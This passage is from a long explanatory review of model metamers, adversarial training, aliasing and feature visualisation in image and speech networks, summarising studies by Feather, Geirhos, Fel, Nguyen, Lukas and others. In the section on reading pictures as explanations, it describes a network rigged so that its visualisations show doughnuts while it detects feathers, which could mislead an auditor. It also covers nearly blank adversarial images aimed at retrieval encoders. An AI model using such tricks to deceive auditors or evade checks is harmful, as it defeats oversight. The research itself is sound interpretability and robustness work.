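Feather and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training would make the sounds more recognisable. In a speech network with an ear model, the small, harmful changes used in this training can be made to the sound wave, before the ear model, or to the cochleagram, after it. Training with either kind of change made the networks more resistant to adversarial examples.

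People found the metamers of four of the five networks trained with changes to the wave significantly easier to recognise than those of the standard network. The exception was CochResNet50 trained with changes of up to 1 in Euclidean distance, whose metamers were no easier to recognise.

This is odd, because CochResNet50 improved when the limit was 0.5, and CochCNN9 improved with the same limit of 1. No obvious rule based on the limit or the network explains why this case failed and the others did not. With 20 listeners, the experiment could have missed a small gain, though the measured difference was close to zero. People still recognised this network's metamers better than those of a network trained with random changes of the same size, so the direction of the changes mattered.

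For both designs, people recognised metamers from the networks trained on altered cochleagrams far more often than those from the standard network, and more often than those from the networks trained on altered waves. Random changes to the cochleagram again did not produce the same benefit. Many late-stage metamers were still unrecognisable.

The experiments don't establish why changing the cochleagram worked better than changing the sound wave. Feather and colleagues conclude only that changes at an intermediate stage may sometimes help more than changes to the input. One possible reason is that a change to the wave reaches the trainable part of the network only after the ear model has filtered it. A change to the cochleagram isn't filtered this way, and can create a pattern that no real sound would produce. Training with these changes may therefore expose the trainable stages to a wider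 range of harmful changes, and so remove more of their odd invariances.

Another possible explanation is that the cochleagram changes were stronger. There is no simple way to give both kinds of training the same strength, because a distance of 1 between two sound waves and a distance of 1 between two cochleagrams are different quantities. But larger changes to the wave did not help CochResNet50 more than smaller ones, as would be expected if strength were the only cause.

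### Aliasing

Changing the design of a speech network can also help. In 2019, Feather and her co-authors studied pooling, the steps at which a network reduces its data to fewer numbers. If the network does this by dropping some of the numbers, a fast variation can become indistinguishable from a slow one. Engineers call this aliasing, and it is why wheels sometimes seem to turn backwards in films.

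Aliasing creates metamers by making different signals identical within the network. For example, if a stage keeps only every second number, a steady signal (1, 1, 1, 1) and a rapid ripple (1, −1, 1, −1) both become 1, 1. Every later stage responds to them identically, so a search that starts from noise can leave the ripple in. Smoothing the signal before shrinking it prevents this. Averaging each pair of neighbours turns the steady signal into 1, 1 and the ripple into 0, 0, so the network can tell them apart.

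Feather and her co-authors altered the pooling in their auditory networks to reduce aliasing, and people found the resulting metamers easier to recognise. Aliasing is therefore one source of the noise, and no theory of hearing gives a reason to build it into a model. But metamers from the deepest layers remained unrecognisable, so most of the problem in those layers must have another cause.

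## How much of the noise comes from the search method

Feather and colleagues started their searches from noise and did nothing to remove it, so the noise in their results might only be left over from the starting point. Other researchers have run very similar searches on similar networks and got recognisable flamingos and sharks, but those pictures might owe more to the researchers' idea of a natural picture than to the network.

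### How the pictures became recognisable

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, credit activation maximisation to Erhan and colleagues, who introduced it in 2009. On image classifiers, simply searching for the image x with the highest activation a(x) tends to produce high-frequency patterns, which are fine detail with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. As Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, explain, researchers therefore added a penalty and maximised

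a(x) − λR(x)

The penalty R(x), also called a regulariser, is large for images that look unlike photographs, and λ sets its weight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied this method to the label scores of a classifier, using the sum of the squared pixel values as the penalty. This penalty keeps the pixel values small but does not depend on whether neighbouring pixels are alike.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used penalties to reconstruct photographs from a network's activations. They minimised

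‖A − A′‖² ÷ ‖A‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

The first term is the square of the mismatch that Feather and colleagues later used for metamers. R₁ adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from their average, which stops any pixel from becoming extreme. R₂ is the total variation, which measures roughness:

R₂(x) = sum over all pixels of (difference from the pixel to the right)² + (difference from the pixel below)²

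If the 10,000 pixels of the grey speckle that fooled the toy dog detector form a square, there are 19,800 pairs of neighbours. About half of the pairs differ, by 0.2 each, so R₂ is roughly 9,900 × 0.04, or 400. A smooth ramp from 0.4 at the left edge to 0.6 at the right uses the same range of greys, but its R₂ is about 0.04. With λ₂ at 0.025, the penalty cancels the 10 points the speckle had gained for "dog". Speckle of half the strength would gain 5 points and lose only 2.5, so the penalty favours fainter speckle as well as smoother pictures.

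In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the penalty with a second network, a generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into a realistic picture. The search changes z instead of the pixels and maximises

a(G(z))

A search that works through an image generator can find only pictures that the generator can produce. The results look very realistic, but Fel and colleagues object that nobody can then tell how much of a picture comes from the network under study and how much from the generator.

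Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) did without a generator. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up large shapes to narrow ones that make up fine detail. The Fourier transform F lists the strength and position of each wave. Olah and colleagues searched over this list, z, and multiplied it by weights w that boost the broad waves:

x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

Here ⊙ means multiplying item by item, and F⁻¹ turns the list back into an image. The search also shifted, rotated and resized the image at random and maximised the average activation, so a pattern that works in only one exact position gains little. The weights make broad shapes quicker to reach than fine detail but don't rule out any image, and on newer networks the fine detail still appears.

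Fel and colleagues turned this preference into a fixed rule, in a method they call MACO. They separated the strength r of each wave from its phase φ, which determines where its peaks fall:

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

"Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization" (2023) treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). It fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases. People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the search can still form objects, but it can't put more energy into fine detail than an average photograph has.

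MACO crops the image at random and adds noise to it during the search, which makes the pictures look more natural but weakens the network's response to them. On a vision transformer called FlexiViT, the target labels scored about 5 on average with both steps, 8.2 without the cropping, and 11.7 without either. As the score rose, the pictures became less like photographs on both of the measures that Fel and colleagues used.

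### Smoothing a metamer

Mahendran and Vedaldi had already found much the same for matched activations. They reconstructed 100 photographs from each layer of a close copy of AlexNet, using three strengths of smoothing. They measured the error as a percentage of the typical distance between the activations of two photographs. For the last layer, which holds the label scores, the error was 5.3% with the weakest smoothing and 8.5% with the strongest. They preferred the strongest for late layers because people could interpret the resulting pictures, which contain sketchy parts of the original object, sometimes in several copies.

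With much weaker smoothing, the matches were still very accurate, but the images barely resembled natural pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such networks have "strong non-natural confounders", meaning unnatural images that the networks can hardly distinguish from real ones. The unrecognisable images were therefore known in 2014, though the paper's illustrations mostly show the more heavily smoothed ones.

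Feather and colleagues added the same two penalties to their metamer search on a standard AlexNet and asked 20 people to name the results. To give smoothing a good chance to work, they made it stronger for later stages, as Mahendran and Vedaldi had done, and chose the weight for the other penalty that improved recognisability most. Because the smoothed images tended to stay too grey, they also tried steps 16 times as large.

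Smoothing helped people name the objects, but the smoothed metamers were still harder to recognise than metamers from an adversarially trained network, and much harder than photographs. So some of the noise comes from the search method, but removing it does not restore most of what people need to recognise the object.

Smoothing also made it harder to match the activations. At the first stage, only 2 of 400 images made with the strongest smoothing matched well enough to count as metamers. At other stages, the smoothed images that passed tended to be poorer matches than the unsmoothed ones. Feather and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious what penalty to use for sounds.

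Other ways of running the search changed the look of the metamers somewhat, but people still recognised few of the late-stage ones. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular search method.

### Three penalties on the same networks

The choice of penalty can change the verdict on a network completely. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* describes matching searches with three settings, all aimed at the activations just before the network's final layer. One setting had no penalty. A "human-leaning" setting combined smoothing, blurring, the Fourier method and small random changes to the image. An "adversarial" setting rewarded the search for making the image look different from the original:

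R(x) = −d(x, original)

Here d is LPIPS, a computed estimate of how different two images look to people. It uses the early layers of an image classifier, adjusted to fit human judgements of similarity.

For each network, the researchers took 100 images and used LPIPS, a perceptual similarity metric, to count how many of the results were closer to the original than to the noise the search started from.

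| Network | No penalty | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, standard | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, robust | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, standard | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, robust | 83% | 86% | 1% |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10, robust | 0.25% | 41% | 1% |

The robust VGG16 seems to share almost no invariances with people without a penalty, but quite a few with the human-leaning penalties. The robust DenseNet-121 goes from the best score in the table to nearly the worst. The poor result for standard networks is more stable, since none of the seven scored above 27% with any setting.

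The percentages are rough. The researchers averaged four versions of LPIPS, which often gave very different results. For the robust ResNet-50's images made without a penalty, LPIPS matched only 54% to the original, whereas three people matched 99.5%. People did not judge the images from the other two settings. The near-zero scores in the last column are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used LPIPS both to guide the search and to score the images.

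The human-leaning penalties also prevented the search from reproducing an original image of random noise, because they removed the fine detail that made up the noise. The smooth look of pictures made with these penalties is therefore not evidence that the network has discarded fine detail.

### Searching for distant images

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for images as different as possible from a reference that still produce the same response. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, has two goals:

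stretch: make ‖A(x) − A(reference)‖ as large as possible

squeeze: make |u(x) − u(reference)| as small as possible

A is either the pixels or all the activations at a chosen stage, and u is the activation of a single unit later in the network, usually the score for one label.

1. Generate 50 random lists of 4,096 numbers, and use a generator trained on natural images to turn each list into a picture.
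2. Run the pictures through the network and measure both quantities.
3. Rank the pictures. One picture outranks another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. Where neither outranks the other, the one with the response closer to the reference's comes first.
4. Use the best 30% to produce 50 new lists, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The search needs no gradients, so it could also work on recordings from living neurons, though Tausani and colleagues have tested it only on artificial networks.

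Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle stage changed texture and colour, and stretching a late stage tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. Tausani and colleagues showed the images to 25 people for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to choose from 12 categories. For a standard ResNet-50, people recognised the late-stage images more often than the others.

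They also gave the images to 12 other networks, half of them robust, and made metamers of the same photographs for comparison. The table shows how often these observer networks chose the right category for images made from the standard ResNet-50. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time.

| Stage | Metamers: standard observers | Metamers: robust observers | Stretched images: standard observers | Stretched images: robust observers |
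|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.9% | 98.9% | 39.7% | 22.4% |
| Middle | 93.9% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 25.6% |
| Late | 31.0% | 12.1% | 77.9% | 63.6% |

A late-stage metamer has to reproduce all of the reference image's activations at the chosen stage, but its pixels can otherwise be anything. A stretched image has to differ from the reference as much as possible at that stage while preserving the score for one label. Tausani and colleagues argue that the results differ because metamers stay close to the reference, whereas stretching moves as far from it as possible without changing the unit's response. That doesn't explain why the more distant images should be easier to classify.

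The generator is probably one reason for the lower noise. It was trained on natural images, so it can't easily produce the fine noise that fills late-stage metamers. Tausani and colleagues noticed that their images lacked the high-frequency patterns usual for standard networks, and suggested that the generator was pulling the search towards natural pictures. But the same generator also made the pixel-stretched images, which observers classified poorly, so it doesn't guarantee a recognisable result. The target of the stretching matters too, because extreme brightness and contrast may make a cup harder to recognise than a change in viewing angle would.

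The metamers in this comparison may also have been poorly matched to their references. At the late stage of the standard network, their average distance from the reference was 357, compared with 385 between two different photographs from the same category. For the robust network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. The standard network's late-stage metamers therefore barely matched their references, and most would probably have failed the checks that Feather and colleagues used. Because of this, the gap between 78% and 31% is not a clean comparison of two kinds of invariance.

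The stretched images also meet a looser standard than metamers do. In a test on the robust ResNet-50, the unit's response to them was on average 34% weaker than its response to the reference, an image optimised to excite it. This was still strong compared with its responses to photographs, but the stretched images preserved only that one value, and only roughly. Such images show how much an image can change while a single label score stays about the same, which is usually much more than it can change while the activations of a whole stage do.

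### What each kind of search can miss

Feather and colleagues left natural-image priors out of their main test because a prior can hide some of the images that a network classifies as a given object. If a search with a prior produces a recognisable dog, the network classifies at least one recognisable image as a dog. It may also classify many noise images as dogs that the search could never reach.

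A search without a prior has the opposite weakness. It starts from noise and stops at a nearby solution, which may be nothing like the images the network is given in practice. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly argued that adversarial examples depend on structured noise that is very unlikely to occur in a natural image.

Whether the noise is representative depends on which images it is compared with. In the toy model with ten detectors, nearly all the images that match a photograph look like speckle, so a search that starts from noise gives a fair idea of them. But photographs are a tiny part of all possible images, and a network that is given only photographs may never receive any of the speckle.

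Noisy metamers are therefore good evidence about what a network accepts, but poor evidence about how it handles photographs. That doesn't make the network much safer if someone can supply noise on purpose, as with the nearly blank images that came first in searches of a photograph collection. The distinction matters more for researchers who use such pictures to explain what a unit does.

### Reading the pictures as explanations

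Researchers who study the inner workings of networks call these pictures feature visualisations. If the picture for a unit shows feathers, they may conclude that the unit detects feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this inference in three ways.

They first built a network in which it fails. In Inception-V1, an image classifier, they took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one, and then combined the three into a new unit:

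new unit = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first part is zero and the new unit behaves like the feather unit. During a visualisation search, E is 0, so the second part is zero and the search produces a doughnut. When they did this for the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no added classifier, made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy. It takes advantage of the fact that visualisations usually excite units much more than photographs do.

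Few people would tamper with a network like this, although a company might to mislead an auditor. The second test therefore used an ordinary Inception-V1. Geirhos and colleagues made a picture for each label using the method of Olah and colleagues. At each layer, they compared the activations produced by the picture with those produced by photographs from the same category. On their scale, 1 means the picture is as similar to the photographs as they are to each other, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs from other categories are.

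The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Until then, the network processed the "cat" picture no more like a picture of a cat than like a picture of a pizza. The method already favours broad shapes and applies random changes to the image to make the result look more natural, but this doesn't ensure that the network processes it like a photograph. The test covered one network and one method. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it as a routine check for new methods.

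The third part is a mathematical proof. Suppose someone knows which images excite a unit most and least, and the unit's activation for each. Many functions agree on those two images and disagree almost everywhere else. So without knowing more about the unit, nobody can guarantee a better prediction for a new image than the midpoint between the two activations, or even say which of the two the new activation will be closer to. This holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only ever rise as their inputs rise. The proof only concerns guarantees, so the pictures may still be informative about a particular trained network.

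Fel and colleagues found some evidence that MACO pictures help people predict what excites a unit. They showed 174 people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would excite a given unit more. People who had seen MACO pictures of the unit did better than those who had seen pictures made with the 2017 method. The 2017 pictures did not significantly improve people's answers compared with seeing no pictures. But all the units came from the output layer, where each stands for one category, so a MACO picture could have helped just by revealing that the unit's category was "shark", without showing how the network recognises sharks.

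Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic picture isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, an accurate picture of the unit may have to look unnatural, and MACO's fixed wave strengths could hide the pattern. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to suggest ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and checking those ideas with other methods, including real photographs that excite the unit.

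## Whether other networks recognise one network's stimuli

Suppose a network responds to a patch of noise as it does to a photograph of a dog. The noise may contain a pattern that people can't see but that all networks trained on photographs have learned to use, or the response may be a quirk of that one network. Researchers can tell these apart by showing the noise to other networks.

### One network's metamers, shown to the rest

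Feather and colleagues reused the metamers from their experiments with people. They gave the metamers made for one network to every other network trained on the same sense, and recorded how often each chose the category of the original photograph or the word in the original recording. They averaged these accuracies for each stage and repeated the test with every other network as the source. The comparison covered 219 stages of 29 image networks and 144 stages of 17 speech networks.

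If the networks shared a code that people lack, AlexNet and VGG-19 would correctly label late-stage metamers from ResNet-50, while people's accuracy would be near zero. If each network had invariances of its own, the other networks would do as badly as people, and their accuracy would rise and fall with people's from stage to stage.

The results fit the second prediction. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet-50, and the same was largely true of metamers from networks trained without labels. Across all the stages, Feather and colleagues found that the other networks' average accuracy correlated closely with people's accuracy, at 0.86 for images and 0.94 for sounds. Feather and her co-authors had seen a similar pattern in 2019, when other networks began to fail at roughly the same depth as people did.

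Feather and colleagues call these invariances idiosyncratic, meaning that one network has them but people and most other networks do not. In *Study*, an MIT News article about the work, senior author Josh McDermott said that "other models don't have those same invariances".

The correlations are weaker evidence against a shared code than their size suggests. People and networks all recognise early-stage metamers, which look almost like the original photographs. If none of them recognised late-stage metamers, that difference alone would produce a high correlation. The other networks' poor accuracy at late stages is stronger evidence. Each accuracy is also an average over many metamers and many networks, so people and networks may succeed on different images, and a network closely related to the source network may do much better than the average.

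A failure in one direction also doesn't show that each network has invariances the other lacks. Suppose, in the toy model with ten detectors, that a second network uses only five of them. Any metamer for the first network also works for the second, because matching all ten numbers includes matching those five. A metamer for the second network doesn't constrain the other five, so the first network probably won't recognise it. In this case, only the second network has invariances that the other lacks. This can't fully explain the results for the real networks, because late-stage metamers from many different networks failed to transfer, and those networks can't all be more invariant than one another.

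Sounds transferred better than images. Other speech networks recognised metamers from the standard CochResNet50 more often than other image networks recognised those from the standard ResNet-50, even though the speech networks chose from 794 labels and the image networks from 16. Feather and colleagues suggest that the ear model is responsible. All the speech networks use the same one, so a metamer can differ from the original in any detail it removes without affecting their answers. The image networks have no fixed stage in common.

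The speech networks were also more alike in other ways, which could have helped the sounds to transfer. All 17 were versions of two designs and were trained to recognise words, whereas the image networks included many designs and several kinds of training.

### Fooling images and twin networks

Networks that differ in design and training might have different quirks. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* describes a more controlled test from the 2014 work on evolved images. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that had the same design and training and differed only in their random starting weights. They evolved patterned images to fool one network in each pair and showed them to the other, in both directions.

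| | Photograph classifiers | Digit classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Both twins gave the image the same label | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Where the labels matched, the original target was more confident | 96.6% | 92.2% |

The two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, which is far above chance with 1,000 labels to choose from, so they had learned many of the same features. They disagreed on the rest even though they differed only in their random starting weights. Some of what makes a fooling image work therefore depends on those starting weights.

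The toy dog detector shows how a label can transfer when the confidence doesn't. The speckle matched the signs of all 10,000 weights and raised the "dog" score by 10 points. Suppose a twin's weights are the same size, but only 75% of them have the same signs. The speckle then adds 7.5 points and takes away 2.5, for a total of 5. With the other 999 labels at 0, the confidence in "dog" is

exp(5) ÷ (exp(5) + 999) ≈ 148 ÷ 1,147 ≈ 13%

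"Dog" is still the twin's top label, but its confidence has fallen from 96% to 13%. The real twins may have behaved similarly. The 6.1% in the table exaggerates the drop, though, because many of the images hadn't reached 99% on the network they were made for either.

Changing the network's design reduced agreement much further. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. These rates are still about 200 times the rate expected by chance.

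Nguyen and colleagues also evolved images to fool three networks at once: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The search used the average of the three networks' confidences. After 4,000 generations, this average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels, and the median over all labels was 65.2%. An average of at least 90% means that each of the three networks had a confidence of at least 70%.

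Other networks recognised these fooling images better than the results for late-stage metamers would suggest, probably because the images contain real clues, which also helped people guess AlexNet's labels. So other networks can again partly recognise the images that people can partly recognise.

However, networks can share a response that people don't. Nearly every network gave the same label to each of the 20 evolved images that Dujmović and colleagues selected, but people preferred other labels that also fitted. Dujmović and colleagues had searched for such images, so their result doesn't show that this is common.

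### Nearly blank images on other encoders

Gupta and colleagues tested their nearly blank images on encoders other than the ones the images were made for. Two of the encoders were versions of CLIP, one of which divides a picture into patches 16 pixels wide and the other into patches 32 pixels wide. As before, the researchers ranked 1,000 ImageNet targets by similarity to each image.

| Image made for | Tested on | Intended target ranked first | Median rank of intended target |
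|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | same encoder | 93.9% | 1 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 1.1% | 176 |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 0.4% | 321 |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | DINOv3 | 0.6% | 386 |
| DINOv3 | same encoder | 85.5% | 1 |
| DINOv3 | CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 0.2% | 449 |

Random guessing would rank the intended target first 0.1% of the time and give it a median rank of about 500. A little of the images' meaning therefore carries over to another version of CLIP, but hardly any carries over between CLIP and DINOv3.

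The search works on all of these encoders. When Gupta and colleagues made new images for the CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, the intended target came first 91.3% of the time. For three sizes of DINOv3, the figure ranged from 72.5% to 96.5%. The encoders share the same weakness, but an image made to exploit it in one almost never works on another.

It is less clear that invariances private to one network are the reason. If a slight crop stops an image from working on its own encoder, the image would probably fail on another encoder even if the two had a lot in common. Metamers are better evidence because they reproduce a network's response to a real photograph, so other networks with the same invariances would recognise them.

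Gupta and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need an image that works on every network, since many search systems use one fixed encoder. The attacker would still need to know how that encoder scores an image, and the system would have to store the image without compressing or cropping it.

### Matching several networks at once

If a metamer looks like noise because one network has invariances of its own, matching several networks at once should make it more recognisable to people, because a change that only one network ignores would spoil the match with the others. Lukas and colleagues tested this by adjusting each image for ten steps to improve the match with one network, then ten steps for the next, and so on, cycling through the group. They then tested the finished images on about 25 networks that hadn't been used to make them.

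In the toy model, this isn't guaranteed to work. If each of four networks has ten detectors, an image has to satisfy 40 equations instead of ten. That still leaves at least 9,960 of its 10,000 directions free, so speckle could satisfy all four networks. Only experiments can determine whether real networks have this much freedom in common.

For some groups of networks, matching metamers to the whole group at once made them much easier for outside networks to recognise. Late-stage metamers matched to four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18) contained objects that the researchers themselves judged recognisable, and outside networks recognised them well. A group of robust convolutional networks gave a similar result. Averaged over the recognising networks, accuracy was 48% for early-stage metamers, 55% for middle ones and 42% for late ones. In most of the researchers'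 previous experiments, late-stage accuracy had been below 20%.

The early-stage figure is surprisingly low, since early-stage metamers from a single network are usually easy to recognise. Lukas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for better late-stage images. The flat pattern across stages is therefore less impressive, because it is partly due to the low early-stage figure.

Transformers didn't follow the pattern. Late-stage metamers matched to four standard transformers didn't look natural, and other networks didn't recognise them. Those matched to four robust transformers looked very natural, but other networks still recognised them poorly. Lukas and colleagues suggest that transformers preserve the overall look of an image but lose details that other networks need to recognise it.

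Lukas and colleagues drew 100 random groups of two to ten networks, mixing designs and kinds of training, and made stimuli that matched 80 images at a middle stage of the networks. Networks outside the group recognised 75% of these stimuli on average. The rate was about 12 percentage points higher for groups that included a robust version of Swin, a transformer, than for groups without it. No other network's inclusion made as large a difference.

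These results fit the idea of idiosyncratic invariances, but they don't exclude a simpler explanation. Each added network supplies more information about the original photograph, which might make the image clearer even if the networks had no idiosyncrasies to cancel out. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of information from a single network.

Feather and colleagues suggest using other networks to screen out metamers that people won't recognise, because this is much cheaper than recruiting people. If people can name the objects in the robust transformers' natural-looking images, which other networks failed to recognise, the screen would wrongly reject those images. It would also wrongly accept images like the 20 that fooled nearly every network but not people.

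### Sharing between families of networks

In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) measured by how much a metamer fails when another network fails to recognise it, which recognition accuracy doesn't measure. They did this in both directions for every pair of network families.

Ono and colleagues used encoding models, which use a network's activations to predict how a person's brain responds to an image. The brain data came from eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs in a scanner. Ono and colleagues took 80 image classifiers from 15 families, such as VGG, ResNet and ViT, and fitted each one to each person's responses in two visual areas: V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and hV4, a later area. This gave 80 × 8 × 2 = 1,280 encoding models.

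For each target photograph, they made one metamer per family. The search started from noise and looked for an image that produced the right predicted brain response in every member of the family at once. There were 600 combinations of person, area and photograph, and so 9,000 metamers. Ono and colleagues then tested each metamer on all the families and measured the error

error = squared difference between the predicted responses to metamer and target ÷ average squared difference between two unrelated photographs

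An error of 0 means the predicted responses are identical, and an error of 1 means they differ as much as the responses predicted for two unrelated photographs. The average error was 0.087 when the metamer and the model came from the same family and 0.413 when they came from different families.

Metamers worked much better within their own family, but they still worked to some extent outside it. Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers, so by comparison this result suggests a good deal of sharing between models. The two results are hard to compare, though. All the encoding models had learned to predict the same brain areas, which makes them more likely to agree, and neither area is at the end of the visual pathway, where one might expect the largest differences.

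Ono and colleagues next asked whether the errors depended on particular pairs of families or on each family's general tendencies. They described the score T for a metamer from family F tested on family G (the average error with a minus sign, so that higher is better) as

T = μ + r(F) + c(G) + R(F, G)

Here μ is the average over all pairs of different families, r(F) is how well other families generally recognise family F's metamers, and c(G) is how well family G generally recognises other families' metamers. R(F, G) is the part specific to that pair.

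General tendencies accounted for most of the pattern. When the models tested had been fitted to the same person as the models used to generate the metamers, these tendencies explained 82.8% of the differences between pairs in transfer averaged over both directions, and 90.7% of the imbalance between the two directions. The part specific to each pair was small, but including it reduced the error in predicting transfer for new photographs by 6.4%. The pattern of transfer was very stable across different sets of photographs, with a reliability of 0.977, where 1 is perfect.

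This imbalance resembles the case of the toy network that used five of another's ten detectors. When one family's metamers work on other families but theirs do not work on it, that family may preserve more of the image. Part of what looks like private invariance in these encoding models may therefore be a difference in how much each family discards.

### Whether people have private invariances too

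The close match between people and networks could also mean that each person, like each network, has invariances of their own. If an image made for one network is meaningless to other networks, an image made to match one person's visual system might be meaningless to everyone else. The metamer test would then reveal nothing special about networks.

The transfer test supports Feather and colleagues' reply that such invariances are avoidable. Other networks recognise metamers from adversarially trained networks better than those from standard ones. Reducing aliasing in a network similarly makes metamers from its intermediate stages easier for other networks to recognise.

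Adversarial training seems to have removed some of the private invariances, because other networks recognised the new metamers better than the old ones. An improvement in people's scores alone would have been weaker evidence, since the training might have replaced one set of private invariances with another that people happened to share. In that case, other networks would have recognised the new metamers no better than the old ones.

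But reducing private invariances doesn't prove that a system can be free of them. People could have far fewer than a standard ResNet-50 and still have some.

Colour vision gives a reason to think that invariances may differ from person to person. People with red-green colour blindness can't tell apart some colours that look different to most people, so they have invariances that most people lack. These differences arise in the eye, at the first stage of vision. Nobody knows whether the later stages that recognise objects also differ between people in this way.

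### Exploring people's metamers directly

Researchers learned a great deal about colour vision without access to anyone's receptors, by asking people which lights looked the same. *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration; Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to photographs. The search starts from a photograph instead of noise, and a person's answers determine how far it goes.

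A network is still needed to choose which changes to try, because a photograph can change in far too many ways to test them all. Kamao and colleagues used a robust ResNet-50 and took activations from an early, a middle and a late stage. At each stage they calculated

G(i, j) = sum over positions k of F(i, k) × F(j, k)

where F(i, k) is the activation of feature i at position k. This table, called a Gram matrix, records which features tend to occur together but not where they occur, so it mostly describes texture. From the tables for 1,000 photographs, a statistical method picked out three main ways in which images differ at each stage. Each could increase or decrease, which gave 18 directions in all.

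1. Change the photograph by some amount in one direction.
2. Show the original and the changed version in random order, for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a repeat of one of them.
3. Ask whether the repeated image was the first or the second.
4. Use the answer to choose the size of the next change, and continue until the estimate of the smallest visible change settles down.

The computer makes each new picture during the experiment, so one session can cover many directions.

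People were less sensitive to changes based on the early stage than to those based on the late stage. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less like human vision than its later processing is.

This seems to be the opposite of Feather and colleagues' finding that people recognise early-stage metamers easily and late-stage ones hardly at all, because the two experiments tested different things. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that don't affect the network's response and tested whether people could still name the object. Kamao and colleagues made changes that do affect the response and tested whether people could see them. An early stage can preserve everything people need to recognise a dog and also respond to fine differences that no one would notice.

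The comparison between stages also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Kamao and colleagues measured all the directions in units of the variation among their 1,000 photographs. One unit at an early stage and one unit at a late stage are equal relative to that variation, but they may not change the picture by the same amount.

The method doesn't require the network's metamers to match people's, because people's answers set the boundary in each direction. But it can find boundaries only in the directions the network supplies, and 18 directions are very few for a colour photograph. It also stops at the first visible change, so it stays close to the original, whereas a network's late-stage metamers can be very far from it.

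Because the method measures one person at a time, it could help test whether people have private invariances. Researchers could take images that one person can't tell from the original and find out whether other people can. Even a clear difference between people would involve small changes in appearance, and wouldn't show that an image one person recognises as a dog could look like noise to someone else.

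## What adversarial training changes and what it leaves

People and other networks both recognise metamers from robust networks better than metamers from standard ones. This is a side effect of adversarial training, which was designed as a defence against adversarial examples and only teaches a network to keep its answer when a photograph changes slightly.

### Training against the worst change

Standard training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

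minimise over θ: average of L(x, y; θ)

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, which is high when the network has little confidence in the correct label. Adversarial training replaces this loss with the highest one that any small change δ to the photograph can cause:

minimise over θ: average of [highest L(x + δ, y; θ) for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Adversarial training puts one search inside another. The inner search holds the weights fixed and looks for the most damaging change to each photograph. The outer search then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed photographs. The most damaging change depends on the weights, so the inner search has to start again after every adjustment, which makes training much slower.

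The limit ε is small. A common choice for ImageNet photographs is a Euclidean distance of 3, which comes to less than 0.008 per colour value if the change is spread evenly. Another common choice caps the change to any single value at 4/255, or about 0.016.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduces a small classification problem to explain how the inner search affects what a classifier learns. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each of which is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.03 towards the correct class.

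A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a shift of 0.03 gives it the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore favours the weak features. If an attacker moves every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the average shift goes from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. Adversarial training produces a classifier that relies only on the strong feature, which the attack hardly affects, so this classifier is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

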